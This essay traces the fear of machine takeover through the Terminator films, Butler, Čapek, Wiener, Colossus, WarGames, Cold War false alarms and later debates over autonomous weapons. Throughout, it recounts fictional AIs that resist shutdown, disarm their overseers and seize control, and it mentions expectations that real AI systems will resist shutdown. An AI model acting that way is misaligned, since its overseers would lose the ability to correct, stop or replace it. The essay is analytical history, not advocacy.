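# The Skynet fear: why people expect machines to take control from humans, and how the story compares with the technical arguments

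## What is Skynet, and what does it do in the films?

Skynet is a fictional military computer network and the main enemy in the *Terminator* films, which James Cameron and Gale Anne Hurd created. In the story, the United States gives Skynet command of the country's strategic weapons, and it becomes conscious and starts a nuclear war against the human race. Six films came out between 1984 and 2019, along with television series, comics and video games. People now also use "Skynet" to mean a machine that somebody trusted with too much power and that might not give it back. The Skynet fear is that machines with control over human affairs will keep it and use it against people.

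Skynet hardly appears in the first two films, *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). It has no face and makes no speeches, and viewers learn what it did from two short accounts by other characters. In the first film, Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, explains to a waitress named Sarah Connor why a machine in human shape is trying to kill her. Her future son will lead the survivors to victory over Skynet, so Skynet has sent the machine back in time to prevent his birth. In the second film, a reprogrammed machine of the same type, sent back by her adult son to protect his younger self, tells Sarah how the war began. Most of what people believe about Skynet's motives comes from these two accounts, which do not quite match.

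### The story in five steps

Put together, they give the following sequence.

1. People hand over strategic defence because the machine performs better. In the 1991 account a company called Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers. Stealth bombers with its computers on board fly without crews and without faults. Congress passes a funding bill, and Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997. "Human decisions are removed from strategic defense," the Terminator says, in a line that appears in an Associated Press article published by WTOP (2026), a Washington radio station. Reese puts it more loosely. In the transcription in Shmoop's *The Terminator Technology and Modernization Quotes*, the computers were "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all".

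2. The system learns fast and becomes self-aware. It learns "at a geometric rate", which means that its knowledge multiplies at each step where a steady learner's would only grow by a fixed amount. Twenty-five days after going online, at 2:14 in the morning on August 29, it is conscious. The film offers little explanation of how. Robo Culture Wiki's *Terminator II* traces the machines' ability to think for themselves to the "neural net processor" of Miles Dyson, a Cyberdyne scientist.

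3. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. As far as the film tells, Skynet has harmed nobody at this point.

4. It judges all humans a threat. This step comes from Reese, who says that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" (some accounts print "humans" for "people") and adds: "Not just the ones on the other side." The addition is easy to miss. A defence network exists to find threats, and during the Cold War it would have looked for them in the Soviet Union. Skynet widens the category until its owners fall into it. "It decided our fate in a microsecond," Reese says. "Extermination."

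5. It uses the weapons it already controls. Skynet fires missiles at Russia, because it expects the Russian counterstrike to destroy its enemies at home. Sarah gives the toll in the opening narration, which Filmsite's *Terminator 2* reproduces: "Three billion human lives ended on August 29, 1997."

Skynet causes the catastrophe using only what the armed forces had already connected to the network. The metal skeletons on the posters come later, in the war against the survivors, who Reese says were hunted by patrol machines built in automated factories.

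Viewers have to connect the third and fourth steps themselves. Reese, who has the story second-hand ("They say..."), mentions no attempt to shut the machine down. He says it "got smart" and decided to attack without provocation. In the 1991 film, people panic and try to shut Skynet down, and it attacks in response. The two versions fit together well enough if the attempted shutdown convinces Skynet that people are dangerous, and most summaries read them that way. But the panic is easy to leave out. The WTOP article goes straight from self-awareness to the missile launch, although it gives self-preservation as Skynet's reason for sending killers back through time.

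The premise was older than Cameron's 1984 film. Brians (1995), in *Terminator vs. Terminator*, says it "seems borrowed" from *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a computer in charge of American nuclear weapons. Artificial workers had also wiped out humanity in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* in the early 1920s. EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* describes Skynet as a defence network that tries to annihilate humanity "by starting World War III". Cameron's version was timely because audiences in 1984 already worried about a third world war.

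### What the later films change

At the end of the second film, Sarah, her son and their Terminator destroy Cyberdyne's research, Dyson dies, and the war may never happen. Brians, a literature professor who studied nuclear war in fiction, liked that the film did not treat the war as inevitable, but he disliked how the characters try to prevent it. The plot assumes that a raid on the right laboratory can uninvent a technology, and he pointed out that the Soviet Union had already disproved this by building its own atomic bomb.

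The later films are consistent with his objection, if only because the series needed its villain back. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), the American military's software developer has acquired Cyberdyne's patents and is building Skynet itself. This Skynet spreads through the internet disguised as a computer virus. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Terminator 3*, the virus is a trick to make the American military grant Skynet autonomy. This changes the first step of the story considerably, because the people in charge now hand over control in an emergency that the machine has staged, rather than because they admire its record. The third step changes too. When the heroes look for Skynet's central computer to shut it down, they find that the program runs on thousands of ordinary machines around the world and can't be stopped by unplugging one of them.

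*Terminator Salvation* (2009) takes place during the war and adds little about its cause. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), the threat is a consumer operating system called Genisys, which is meant to link people's devices but also connects to the country's defences. The public would hand over control by installing it. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores the three films before it. The raid in the 1991 film succeeds and Skynet never exists, but some years later a different system called Legion, designed for cyberwarfare, turns on humanity.

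Across the films, the cause of the disaster changes from a defence programme to a virus, then to an operating system, then to a rival project with no connection to Cyberdyne. By 2019 the films suggest that people will keep building such systems and connecting them to weapons, so the danger no longer lies in a single machine. This idea is bleaker than the 1991 film's, and arguably more interesting.

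### The inefficiency version

In their speeches, neither Reese nor the Terminator mentions human inefficiency or whether people are of any use. A popular retelling nonetheless has the computers decide that humans are inefficient and remove them.

In the 1991 story, generals and politicians give the machine control of weapons because they find that computers fly bombers better than pilots do. The retelling turns this concern for efficiency into the machine's reason for using the weapons.

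This difference changes the kind of danger the story describes. In the films, Skynet attacks to protect itself from people who can switch it off, and it needs no opinion on whether they deserve to live. In the inefficiency version, the machine judges human worth, so it must have a standard to measure people by, either one it was given or one it made up. The trigger is different as well. The operators of 1997 bring on the attack by trying to shut Skynet down, whereas people condemned as inefficient could be killed even if they never tried to shut the machine down. Researchers who expect real AI systems to resist shutdown have reasons that don't depend on the systems having a low opinion of humans.

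Self-protection does not explain everything Skynet does. Once the missiles have landed, few people can be left who are able to shut anything down, yet the war goes on for decades. Reese speaks of camps "for orderly disposal" and shows Sarah the barcode that a laser burned into his arm, which looks like much more than self-defence. But the Skynet of the 1984 film counts every living person as a threat, and it is right to, because the survivors eventually destroy its defences.

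The 2015 film adds to the confusion by letting Skynet talk. It complains that mankind "pays lip service to peace" and boasts that primates took millions of years to evolve while it evolves in seconds. A viewer who first met Skynet there could reasonably conclude that it looks down on people. The inefficiency version is therefore understandable, but it is still wrong about the first two films.

Other stories have given machines other reasons, and four of them come up again and again:

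- Threat: people could stop the machine, so it strikes first or strikes back, as Skynet does.
- Inefficiency: people fall short of the machine's standard, as they do for Nomad, a space probe in a 1967 episode of *Star Trek* that destroys whatever it finds imperfect.
- Protection: the machine takes charge to save people from themselves, like the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), which seizes power to put an end to human wars.
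- Indifference: the machine has nothing against anybody and people are simply in the way, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips and uses up the whole world as raw material.

The ending of such a story depends a good deal on the machine's motive. A protective machine rules people because it wants them alive and obedient. A machine that feels threatened may prefer them dead, though it might in principle settle for being left alone. People have nothing to negotiate about with a machine that is indifferent to them.

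### Automation, control and AI agents

Four terms help in setting the films beside real technology, and the 1991 plot happens to illustrate three of them in order.

Automation means giving a machine a task or decision that people used to handle. Lifts without attendants are an example, and so are Cyberdyne's pilotless bombers. Automation does not by itself determine who is in charge. Somebody still orders the bomber to take off, and somebody can call it back.

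A transfer of control is a change after which a machine, not a person, makes a decision that matters. In the film it happens on August 4, when Skynet takes over the decisions in strategic defence. In real life it can be hard to tell when control has passed to a machine. The article on WTOP describes Lavender, an Israeli military system that scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants. The scoring is automated, but the Israeli military says that its analysts examine the suggested targets independently, together with high-ranking officers. People still make the decision if that review is thorough, but if they mostly approve the system's suggestions, control has in practice passed to the machine, whatever the official rules are.

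Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that affect them. In the film, this happens on August 29, when people try to shut Skynet down and fail. A transfer of control is different because people can still reverse it. For example, a country that lets a computer run its power grid has not lost control if it can take the job back next week. The loss is sudden and violent in the films, but under this definition it could also happen gradually, through many separate decisions to rely on machines, without any revolt.

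The fourth term, "AI agent", is newer than the films. It means an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (the window where programmers type instructions to a computer). If asked why a website is broken, a chatbot will suggest a reason, while an agent will open the files, change them, run the site to see whether it works, and try again if it does not. Skynet would count as an extreme example of an agent because its tools include missiles.

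None of these definitions includes consciousness, and an agent with no inner life could still do things that its owners cannot stop. In the films, everything goes wrong when Skynet becomes self-aware, which makes good drama.

### Three fears under one name

People who say they are afraid of AI taking over may mean quite different things. In *Apocalypse Delayed*, a textbook chapter on the second film, Curtin mentions the growing fear of an AI takeover and "even fear of A.I taking away people's jobs" in the same sentence. The WTOP article likewise lists risks to jobs, mental health, the balance of war and peace, and humanity itself.

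The fear of losing a job to a machine is about automation, and it can come true without the machine having power over anyone. An employer makes the decision and could reverse it. The *Terminator* films barely touch on this fear. The stealth bomber pilots replaced in the second film presumably had to find other work, but the film doesn't discuss what happened to them.

The films are mostly about machines killing people. That can happen without a revolt, because a weapon that selects its own targets can kill people while doing exactly what its owners want.

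Being ruled by a machine is different again, because people survive but no longer have a say. The films contain more of this than their reputation suggests. A review of *Terminator 2* on Roger Ebert's site describes the world after the war as "ruled by machines", and Reese says that Skynet kept some prisoners alive to load bodies. But Skynet still aims to exterminate people. *Colossus* is a purer example of machine rule, because its computer intends to govern people for their own good.

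The Skynet fear is about machines killing and ruling people, not taking their jobs. Job losses could be connected to the other two, for instance if people who no longer do a kind of work also lose the ability to take it back, but that connection needs a separate argument. Figures on lost jobs do not show that machines are about to seize power, nor does a machine's resistance to being switched off show whether anyone's job is safe.

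## Where did the fear come from before The Terminator?

The idea that machines will end up in charge of people is about 120 years older than Skynet, and its first well-known version involved no violence. The English writer Samuel Butler thought that people would become the servants of machines by looking after the ones they could no longer do without. Killing entered the story around 1920, and nuclear weapons were added during the Cold War.

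### Butler's argument from dependence

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Butler, signed "Cellarius". He was 27 and farming sheep in the colony. According to Taylor and Dorin, who have reviewed early ideas about evolving machines, Butler had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in 1859, and it influenced him greatly.

Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines* that people were making their own successors. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive species from which modern machinery had descended. Steam engines cannot breed, but people build them, improve them and scrap the inferior models, so human industry does for machines what natural selection does for animals, only much faster.

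In his 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines," Samuel Butler expected machines to succeed humans without attacking them. People already spent their working lives stoking and repairing engines, and every improvement meant that more people did so. "Day by day we are becoming more subservient to them," he wrote. He thought the machines would treat people rather well, as a farmer treats his horses, because they would need people to feed and mend them. At the end of the letter he called on his readers to destroy every machine at once. If they found that impossible, he argued, their servitude had already begun.

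That last remark holds up better than the zoology. It suggests judging who is in control by whether people can still get rid of the machines, a test that doesn't depend on what the machines want, or on whether they want anything. Christchurch would have passed easily in 1863, because New Zealand's first public steam railway opened there only that December, almost six months after the letter, and was only a few miles long. But in Britain, where Butler had grown up, steam already drove the mills and the trains.

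Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a traveller in a country that has abolished machinery. The inhabitants once destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years, a cutoff they chose after a long dispute over a mangle that washerwomen used. They keep a museum of their old machines, as Time's *The Mind in the Machine* recalls. The book that persuaded them takes up several chapters and has two main arguments. One is that machines might become conscious. Their lack of consciousness now proves little, because molluscs have little consciousness either and much more conscious animals came later. The other argument is again about dependence. The Erewhonian author writes that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," since people would die out within weeks if all machines vanished overnight, and so must keep serving them.

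It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. Singularity Weblog's *Samuel Butler and the Technological Singularity* presents him as a man who saw where things were heading and feared it. But he was a satirist, and in 1865 he published a second newspaper piece, "Lucubratio Ebria", reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914), in which he argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs that make their owners more capable. The argument from dependence doesn't depend on whether he was sincere, but it has a gap. Relying on something leaves a person vulnerable to its failure, but doesn't show that the thing governs them. People would starve without wheat, for example, but wheat doesn't control them. Butler filled this gap by giving machines interests of their own.

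### Robots that call people parasites

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first staged in Prague the following year, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. The robots are artificial people of flesh and blood, which a company manufactures for sale. According to Nemenyi (2023), they are two and a half times as productive as a human and so cheap that companies and governments order them by the hundred thousand, until they have replaced human labour altogether. The general manager dreams of turning mankind into an aristocracy with millions of mechanical slaves, but the birth rate falls to zero. When a robot starts gnashing its teeth, the company sends it to the stamping mill, and it goes without complaint.

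Humanity is already dying out when the revolt begins. Unlike Skynet, which never explains itself in the first two *Terminator* films, Čapek's robots issue a proclamation. They say that they are more highly developed, stronger and more intelligent than humans, and that man is a parasite on them. They order robots everywhere to kill all humans, spare the factories and railways, and then return to work. One of their leaders, Radius, tells the manager's wife that people do nothing but give orders and talk, and that he wants to be the master. The robots let one man live, a builder called Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do.

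In the famous play *R.U.R.*, robots condemn people for being useless. Their complaint is partly true, because the company that makes them has left people with nothing to do. The popular claim that Skynet found humans inefficient fits *R.U.R.* well, but it may not come from the play, since people could easily have arrived at the same motive independently.

The first audiences of *R.U.R.* in 1921 knew assembly lines, which Henry Ford had introduced in 1913, and had just lived through a mechanised war. They had also seen a workers' revolution in Russia, so the play's proclamation to the robots of the world would have sounded familiar. The play is at least as much about the treatment of workers as about machines, which makes it uncertain evidence of what people then feared from technology.

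Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared in the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, the same year Ford set up a department for what its managers had begun to call "automation". In the story, robots arrive in a small American town with a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They follow it by taking over driving because it is dangerous, and they soon put a stop to most kitchen work and hobbies for the same reason. They give drugs or brain surgery to people who are unhappy with this. The robots' inventor, who wrote the directive after seeing what war had done to his own world, tries to destroy the central machine that runs them and fails. At the end, the main character sits with his hands folded because there is nothing he is allowed to do.

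The story is so unpleasant because the robots can't recognise any of the harm they do. It also fills the gap in Butler's argument without giving machines interests of their own. The robots take control because someone told them to keep people safe and they have the power to insist on it. Williamson later connected the story with the atomic bomb, and with the feeling that inventions made with good intentions might turn out disastrously.

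### Turing's remark

Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, made the same prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, from Manchester. Most of the talk concerns how a machine might learn from experience. Near the end, Turing supposed that such machines were possible. He thought they would soon surpass human abilities, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Sooner or later, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and he referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*. He also expected opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but told them not to worry because they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

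A piece published by Oxford University Press (2018) argues that Turing was mocking predictions of doom, and that he referred to a satirical novel to show it. The piece also cites his remark from the same year that people might equally fear being overtaken by "the pig or the rat". That remark is playful, but it comes from a second BBC talk in which Turing went on to say that the danger from machines was much closer than the danger from pigs. He called it "remote" but "not astronomically remote", as IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* also reports, and thought that if it came at all it would almost certainly be within a thousand years. He most likely found the idea funny and also believed it. He spent only a few sentences on it, and did not explain how machines that were cleverer than people would come to be in charge.

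### Wiener against Samuel

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Time reported his prediction that a "second industrial revolution" would devalue the human brain as the first had devalued the arm, with automatic factories that would "pay the help (if any)". According to the magazine, many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism.

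In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed a common reason for dismissing Butler, the assumption that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and that its makers can therefore always step in and change course. His counterexample was a checkers program developed by IBM. It scored possible moves by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. From time to time, it paused to review past games and work out which weighting of those factors went with winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the man who had programmed it, and its tactics and even its weightings could surprise him.

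Wiener's main argument requires only that the machine be faster than people, not cleverer. He wrote that people may eventually understand a machine's decision, but long after the machine has carried it out. Similarly, a driver whose brakes work can still hit a wall by reacting too late. Wiener compared the operator's position to ataxia, a condition in which patients have sound muscles but cannot stand because they cannot sense where their limbs are. An operator with a hand on the off switch likewise cannot stop the machine in time if the warning arrives too late.

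Speed matters because machines carry out instructions literally. Wiener cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. His industrial example is a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. (Six months is a long time not to look in the warehouse.)

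Wiener also wrote about "push-button war". He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to press the button. They would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might sacrifice national survival to win on points. He concluded that people using a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

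Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man who had lost to the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of his reply. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote. He said that it does not work by magic, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion too.

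Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes newspaper coverage of the quarrel that presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler and IBM's expert as his opponent. But Wiener and the expert had mostly argued about different things.

Samuel's reply is a good answer to one passage in Wiener's article. Wiener compared machines to slaves. Owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He imagined a clever Greek slave managing a dull Roman master. But the Greek had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener gave no reason to think a machine would have any.

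Samuel's reply does not answer the bottle factory example. The intentions there are entirely the owner's, as Samuel says they must be, and the owner is still ruined. People also have no more time to react just because the machine lacks a will. Samuel himself gave Wiener some support on this point. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article in *Fortune*, reports his explanation of why the program beat him. It used nothing unknown to people, but made in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. Samuel meant this to be reassuring, but he was describing the same difference in speed that worried Wiener.

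Wiener's argument also has gaps. He wrote that the checkers program escaped "from the completely effective control" of its maker, but it only beat Samuel at a game, and he could have switched the computer off at any time. The danger arises only if people connect a fast machine to something irreversible and give themselves no way to interrupt it. Wiener assumed that they would, at least in war, but didn't explain why.

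Samuel never changed his mind. He told Burck that people would stay in control because they would have to understand thinking better than the machine did in order to teach it. He guessed that the chance of anyone building a working copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called the later fears an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". By then, two decades of experience supported his view, since computers had done a great deal of good and had not taken over anything. Wiener might well have accepted the remark about man's failings. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers could get the upper hand, he said that they could, and that the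 danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

### The automation debate of the 1960s

Most Americans who worried about automation in those years worried about wages. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that manufacturers in the United States had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. *Statues of Daedalus*, by the writer Michael Harrington (1965), reports that ten men in the car industry could make as many engine blocks in 1964 as 400 men had made in 1954. Harrington also wrote that output per hour of work grew by 2 percent a year between 1909 and 1947, and by 3.6 percent a year in the early 1960s.

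*Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) describes two schools of opinion on unemployment. "Expansionists" blamed weak demand, which a government could fix by spending more or taxing less. "Structuralists" blamed automation and wanted retraining and help for towns that had lost their industry. The AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Walter Reuther, who led the car workers' union, was unenthusiastic because he did not think Americans were ready to use the free time intelligently.

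On 22 March 1964, four days after Wiener's death, a group calling itself the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*, a critical account, counts thirty-four signers, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and Harrington. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machinery. The signers focused mostly on cybernation, predicting a system of almost unlimited productive capacity that would need less and less human labour. They concluded that this would break the link between work and income, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

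By the same account, more than five hundred newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum within about a year, and many readers were unconvinced. Burck called the committee "offbeat" and expected the computer to go down in history for keeping the economy growing. An article in The New York Review of Books cited a Labor Department study of thirty-six large industries over the coming decade. The study found that sixteen had no likelihood of using computers and six might use them only in their offices. The other fourteen could use them to control production, but eight of those already had very little handwork left to replace. The sociologist Daniel Bell accused writers on cybernation of an "apocalyptic vision" in an exchange of letters with Keyserling in the same magazine.

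In August 1964 Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Officials had been discussing such a body since the Kennedy administration, so the memorandum was probably not the cause. Its members included Bell, Reuther, and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. The commission reported in early 1966 and sided more with the expansionists. The members wrote that technology eliminates jobs, but not work, and that slow growth in demand was the main cause of the high unemployment of the preceding years. But their recommendations included public jobs for people who could find no others and a minimum income for families, which was fairly close to what the memorandum's signers had asked for.

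By then unemployment was falling. It averaged 5.2 percent in 1964, 3.8 percent in 1966 and 3.5 percent in 1969, when over eight million more Americans had jobs than in 1964. A large tax cut and the Vietnam War did much to lower unemployment, so the boom does not prove that nobody lost a job to automation. But the signers of the 1964 memorandum had said that growth could no longer provide enough work, and it did provide enough for the rest of the decade.

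People raised the question of control throughout, though it got much less attention. Burck separated it from the question of jobs more clearly than most. He listed three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become so intelligent that people would be inferior, and that their "neat, clean" answers would tempt people into giving up important decisions. He thought unemployment was what worried "the columnists and commentators".

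Burck drew on an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler to discuss the fear of giving up decisions to computers. They warned that a computer that plots a new highway from physical measurements may leave out the ugliness it will cause, and that officials accept the route because the printout looks so decisive. They also worried that military computers would react so quickly that the people nominally in charge would have no time to judge anything. Burck thought competition would prevent the problem in business, because a company that left its thinking to a machine would be vulnerable to smarter rivals. That is true as long as the machine's judgement is worse than the manager's, but competition of this kind offers no protection in a nuclear command post.

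Other critics used the language of masters and servants for something broader than computers. Hong quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who wrote that people were becoming the servants of the machine they had created to serve them. The historian Lewis Mumford used the word "megamachine" for technology together with the bureaucracy that ran it. He liked to tell how the astronaut John Glenn flew his capsule by hand when its automatic controls began to fail, and radioed to earth, "Let man take over!" The social scientist Donald Michael wrote mostly about employment in *Cybernation* (1962), the pamphlet that made the word popular, but he also foresaw a small class of people who understood the computers and a public that could not follow their decisions. These writers feared institutions that nobody could argue with, and hardly any of them expected a computer to seize power for itself.

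### Colossus

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States gives a computer sole command of its nuclear missiles. In the film, the President says on television that the machine cannot act out of anger or fear. Its designer, Charles Forbin, has sealed it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defences to stop enemies from interfering with it, which also stops him from doing so.

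Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer and demands a connection to it. When the two governments nervously cut the line, each machine launches a missile at the other's country, and one of the missiles destroys its target before the politicians give in. Technicians secretly try to disarm the remaining missiles during maintenance, but Colossus has been watching and explodes two warheads in their silos. It announces that it will abolish war and govern mankind, offering a choice between "the peace of plenty" and "the peace of unburied dead".

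Forbin's mistake is understandable. A deterrent is more credible if nobody can switch it off, but that means its builders can't either. The story was also closer to real defence work than Čapek's or Williamson's had been to the factories of their day. Since 1958 the United States Air Force had been running SAGE, a network of IBM computers that combined reports from radar stations and guided fighter aircraft towards approaching bombers. People still gave the order to shoot, but intercontinental missiles, which arrive in about half an hour, left them far less time to decide than bombers did.

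### False alarms and *WarGames*

By the late 1970s the American warning centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, relied on computers to estimate from satellite and radar signals whether an attack had begun. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a large-scale Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, missile crews went on alert, and the President's emergency command aircraft left the ground without him. Within about six minutes officers had checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected anything. The attack on the screens came from a training scenario running on the live system by mistake.

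On 3 June 1980 the displays went wrong again. They should have shown zeros for the number of incoming missiles, but twos appeared in changing positions, so the attack seemed to grow and shrink. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had again detected nothing. The fault recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failing 46-cent chip. The American press reported the alarms in both years at the time.

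The best-known case, that of Stanislav Petrov, cannot have influenced *The Terminator* or its 1984 audience, because the Soviet military kept it secret and it became public only in the 1990s. On 26 September 1983 Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

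None of these computers had a will. The alarms fit Samuel's description of machines, including his exception for the "infrequent case of malfunctioning." They also fit Wiener's warning, because the people on duty had only minutes to find out that the machine was wrong. They did so in time in 1979 and 1980 because they had a second source of information and the authority to believe it.

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, the government takes control of nuclear launches away from missile crews. A surprise drill shows that 22 percent of the crews would fail to launch when ordered, so officials replace them with a computer that has spent years running simulated wars. A teenager looking for video games connects to it by telephone and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War". The computer plays to win, makes its simulated Soviet attack look real to the generals, and begins searching for the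 launch codes. It isn't hostile to people, and it doesn't distinguish the game from a real war. When a general asks why they can't just unplug it, an adviser explains that a shutdown would trigger the silos to launch, as if the command centre had been destroyed. Trying to shut down Skynet also starts a war, but in *WarGames* the cause would be a safety rule that people wrote.

This is almost the machine that Wiener described in 1960, trained on war games to win on points. In the film, the computer plays tic-tac-toe against itself until it learns that good play always ends in a draw. It then tries every nuclear strategy in the same way and gives up. Wiener had also used tic-tac-toe, as an example of a game simple enough to have a complete theory, and said that war had no such theory.

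President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* on its opening weekend in 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether intruders could really break into military computers. A week later, the chairman told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan's question eventually led to a directive on computer security in September 1984, a month before *The Terminator* opened. In that film, Reese needs only a few lines to tell Sarah Connor about a defence computer that starts a nuclear war, and many people in the audience probably already knew most of that story from *WarGames*.

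## When has Skynet come up in public debate since 1984?

Since 2014, people have brought up Skynet or the Terminator in debates about autonomous weapons, nuclear command and, in 2026, AI agents that broke out of a test. They have drawn very different conclusions. An American general used the film to argue for restraint, while a senator joked about it and concluded that the United States should build faster.

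### Musk, Hawking and Gates

In June 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, said on CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, which he thought could be dangerous. He said there had been films about this, "like *Terminator*". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon, and that governments should probably oversee it.

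In December 2014 the BBC asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about his new speech software, which predicted the words he wanted. He replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself much faster than people evolve. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on Reddit that he was concerned too. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to be a concern.

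The three men were warning about future systems that would be better than people at nearly everything, not about a particular decision that somebody was about to hand to a machine. Hawking and Gates did not mention the film in these warnings, though newspapers often printed a picture of its metal skeleton beside such stories.

Later in 2015, a teacher wrote to Hawking on Reddit about "The Terminator Conversation" that came up in every course on AI. The teacher thought the media had exaggerated the danger. Hawking agreed that the media often misreported it, but he still thought it was real. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied. He wrote that people who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants, and that he did not want humanity to be in the position of the ants. The danger he described comes from indifference and has little to do with Skynet, which attacks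 because it feels threatened.

### The "Terminator conundrum"

By then, human rights groups were campaigning against weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in London in April 2013, wanted them banned. In July 2015 more than a thousand AI researchers, along with Hawking and Musk, signed an open letter calling for a similar ban. Their main worry was that such weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles and end up with dictators and terrorists. The danger in that case comes from the owner, because the weapon does what its owner wants.

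The campaign's name invited comparison with the films, which some of its supporters regretted. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who helped organise the letter, complained that "killer robots" made people think of the Terminator and therefore of the distant future. He worried about much simpler machines, such as armed drones with slightly better software.

American intelligence officers seem to have been less sensitive about the name. In May 2015 the news site *The Intercept* published documents about a National Security Agency program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who moved like couriers for al-Qaeda. The agency had called it SKYNET. One person it had flagged was Ahmad Zaidan, the Islamabad bureau chief of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, whose job included interviewing militants. (Britain's armed forces have a better excuse for their Skynet communications satellites,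 the first of which went up in 1969.)

General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking American military officer, brought the film into official debate in 2016 when he spoke of a "Terminator conundrum". According to the Associated Press article on WTOP, this is the problem of machines that can make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people have agreed on the rules. He compared an autonomous weapon to a Terminator because it would make the battlefield much more complex and have "no conscience".

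Selva was referring to the decision to kill a particular person in battle. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which restricts autonomous weapons without clearly forbidding them. Selva told a Senate committee in July 2017 that he wanted to keep such restrictions because he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. He also wanted research to continue, so that the United States would know the weaknesses of weapons that less scrupulous countries might build. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014 and still had no treaty ten years later.

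### Cameron's warning and the nuclear pledge

James Cameron, who directed the first two films, told the Canadian broadcaster CTV in July 2023 that he had warned people in 1984 and they hadn't listened. He called the use of AI in weapons the biggest danger. Canal 26's *James Cameron, director de Terminator* (2026) reports that he expected something like a nuclear arms race, with each country building the weapons because it was sure the others would. He imagined computers fighting too fast for people to intervene or calm things down. He also said that companies would teach their systems greed and armed forces would teach theirs paranoia.

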